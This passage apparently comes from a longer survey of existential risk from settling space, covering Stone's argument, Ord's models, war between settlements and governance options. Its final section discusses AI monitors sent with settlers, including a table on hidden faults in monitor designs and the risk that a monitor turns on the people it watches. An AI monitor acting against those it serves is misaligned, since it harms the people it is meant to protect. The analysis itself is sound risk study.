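Stone thinks the likeliest motive would be to end suffering on an enormous scale, but the formula works for any motive and for accidents.

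Stone also gives personal guesses about particular threats, including these:

| Threat | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |

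These numbers are weak evidence. For most of the speculative physics on the list, Stone entered 10% to express uncertainty and said that 1% would be more conservative. Stone also said in the comments that "probably" in the title meant just over 50%.

Finnveden objected that the 50% for vacuum decay is only the probability that it could happen, while the argument requires that somebody could cause it. Stone answered that advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden replied that physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms to make it from. Finnveden seems right that something can be consistent with physical law and still be impossible to build.

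### How far the premises hold

The formula leads to near-certainty only if p stays above some fixed level. If p starts at one in a billion a year for each of 1,000 systems and halves every thousand years, the total risk over all future time is about 0.14%. New settlements would add to this risk, but settlers cannot travel faster than light, so in the long run the number of systems can grow no faster than the cube of time. If p keeps halving, it eventually falls faster than the number of systems grows. Stone gives no strong reason to think p would stay constant, though it is equally hard to be confident that it would keep falling for millions of years.

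Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's essay, calculated that p, each system's contribution to the risk, could be only about one in ten trillion per century if the total risk from 100 billion settled systems is to stay at 1% a century. Ord doubts this is achievable if every system has the means to destroy the rest.

The assumption of independence also needs qualifying, because all civilizations are subject to the same physics. If there is a 10% chance that physics allows some weapon, the risk from it can't exceed 10%, however many civilizations try to build it. By the survey's reported averages, the chance that vacuum decay is both possible and within reach of technology is roughly 9%, so even with an unlimited number of reckless civilizations, there would be about a 91% chance that nobody ever causes it. Stone answers that the list contains many threats and that one or two are probably real.

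The fifth premise is plausible for vacuum decay but much less so for machines. Stone believes that attackers always win when both sides have the best possible technology, but acknowledges that few people who have discussed it with him agree. Finnveden puts the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50%. Even a defence that stopped 99.9% of attempts might not be enough. If p stayed constant, the same risk would still build up, but a thousand times more slowly. The outcome changes if a successful attack destroys only the nearest systems, because the survivors can then resettle them.

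Ord offers a simple model that includes both the benefits and the dangers of spreading out. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the others too, and survivors can resettle any planets that are lost. With n planets, the chance of losing everyone in a century is approximately

0.1ⁿ + n / 1,000,000

as long as n is well below a million.

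| Planets | Chance of losing everyone in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

The earlier formula for common-cause failure kept the shared risk c fixed, whereas here every new planet adds to it. With the probabilities Ord chose, the safest number of planets is six. Those probabilities are arbitrary, but changing them doesn't raise the best number much. It would be 19 if each planet had a 50% chance of destroying itself, or nine if each instead had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying everyone.

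If each of the 800,000 habitats were as dangerous and independent as one of Ord's planets, the risk would be about 55% a century. Habitats around one star are probably much safer, because few would have the resources to build such a weapon alone and their neighbours could see within an hour what they were doing.

### War between settlements

Other writers worry more about ordinary conflict. The philosopher Phil Torres, whose paper Ćirković was answering, expects settlers to diverge into many species with different politics and religions. He thinks they would live in constant fear of one another, and that light lag would prevent any central authority from keeping the peace. The political scientist Daniel Deudney also argues, in *Dark Skies* (2020), that expansion into space increases the risk of extinction. As Stone recalls it, a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return,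 because its culture would drift away from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control it.

Ćirković replies that war between stars would hardly ever be worthwhile. Defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies and information, and could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Billions of unclaimed stars would be easier to exploit. These are good reasons not to attack for plunder, but weaker reasons not to attack out of fear, the motive that concerns Branwen.

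Ćirković also argues that aggression comes from biological evolution, so beings who had left biology behind would probably be more peaceful. That seems optimistic, because competition for resources can favour aggression even among beings with no inherited tendency towards it. Aviel Parrack, another commenter on Stone's essay, points out that groups devoted to growth would gradually gain resources at the expense of groups that preferred to spend them on art or comfort.

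Ćirković rejects Torres's suggestion that settlers might build weapons able to destroy galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. But an attacker who only wants to kill the inhabitants doesn't need to scatter stars or blow up planets, and replicators would collect most of their energy as they spread. *The nutshell kings* (Ćirković, 2022) replies partly that people already have weapons capable of ruining their only planet, and that this danger will remain as long as they have no other.

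For threats such as vacuum decay, Ćirković uses an "asteroid test", which accepts a human-made risk if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk, traditionally put at about one in 100 million a year. If each settled system had a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of destroying everyone, ten systems would together reach that limit.

Hanson mainly fears war within the Solar System, before anyone can leave it. In nature, prey becomes harder to catch as it becomes scarce, which usually saves the last few. If raiders destroyed 10% of the remaining habitats each year, about 20 of the 800,000 would be left after a century, but if good telescopes let them keep destroying 80,000 a year, none would be left after ten years. Hanson thinks raiders might map even the hundred billion or so distant comets where people could hide, and therefore recommends hidden refuges.

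*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* concludes that splitting a civilization between stars is riskier than the astronomical disasters the split would guard against. Astronomers can predict such disasters, but nobody can predict how a distant civilization will develop. Settlers sent to another star might return after a few million years with better weapons, wanting Earth. The paper recommends that people either stay in the Solar System or all move to a new star together.

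The conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from predictability alone, and the paper doesn't estimate the chance of such a war. It does estimate a 1% chance per billion years that a star will pass within 100 AU of the Sun. Even a tiny yearly chance of war would outweigh that danger. But the alternative depends on huge shared machinery. If the proposed sunshade failed after the Sun had become a red giant, life on Earth would end within hours unless a replacement was ready.

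### Rules, monitors and inspectors

Stone would ban interstellar travel until there is a government that can spread along with the settlers. That government would have to know every route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe, detect anyone who attempted to cause one, and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. Stone admits that this sounds authoritarian and comes close to describing God.

Ord has long favoured a common constitution for all settlements, which would ban hostile acts, advanced weapons, and improper seizures of territory. Settlers could agree to it before they left, but their descendants would have to keep it with nobody nearby to enforce it. People ten light-years away would see a violation ten years later, and ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another century to arrive. The rules would also be hard to write, because lasers that push spacecraft and engines that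 move asteroids can serve as weapons. Banning them would make it harder for a settlement to defend itself or rebuild. A constitution also does little about accidents, a problem Ord says he had not fully appreciated before reading Stone.

Ord suggests limiting accidents by building settlements that lack the means to cause a catastrophe, such as unstaffed outposts, low-technology societies, or virtual worlds whose residents cannot affect anything outside. These would be safe for their neighbours, but they would make poor backups because a low-technology society could not replace a lost industry, and people in a virtual world would depend on whatever maintained their machines.

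A commenter who writes as Buck expects AI monitors to travel with settlers and stop them from breaking the law. Such monitors could act immediately, without waiting for orders from another star, but the settlers would have to decide how similar to make them. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a hidden fault:

| Arrangement | Chance that every settlement has a faulty monitor | Chance that at least one settlement has no working monitor |
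|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Four designs, each used in a quarter of the settlements | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |
| All four designs in every settlement | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

The second arrangement is safest if the main danger is a monitor that turns on the people it watches, but the third is much better if the main danger is one settlement building a weapon that kills everyone, provided that any one monitor can block the project. Giving each monitor that power means a single faulty monitor design could paralyse every settlement at once.

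Mutual inspection would avoid giving so much power to one system. Settlements around the same star could send inspectors to one another, much as the MX shelters were designed to let the Soviet Union count missiles. But inspectors would have to know where every habitat was, which would defeat concealment, and they could bring in diseases or faulty software. Inspectors sent to another star would have to live permanently in the settlements they inspected, and after a few generations their descendants might be more loyal to their neighbours than to the people who sent the inspectors.

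Parrack long opposed strong government in space for fear of tyranny, but has become more open to it. If defenders always had the advantage, a settlement that tortured its own people would be as safe from outside interference as any other. Parrack imagines giving enforcement power to tightly restricted AI systems, under rules that people could amend as their cultures changed. Nobody yet knows how to build an AI that people could safely trust with that much power.

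Ćirković thinks central control could do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent, because history's greatest atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity rather than from diversity. It would also expose every habitat to the same failure, because a government that turned into a permanent tyranny would rule them all.

Habitats could also be physically dispersed without each being politically independent. Ord doubts that adding people to a well-governed system increases the danger as much as adding another independent government. The 800,000 habitats could therefore belong to six or ten self-governing groups, each with its own industry, software and monitors. An attacker would still have to find and hit every habitat, but only a few governments could start a catastrophe. The groups would have to stay separate and not split further, because a conquest would bring back central control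 and every breakaway would create another independent actor.
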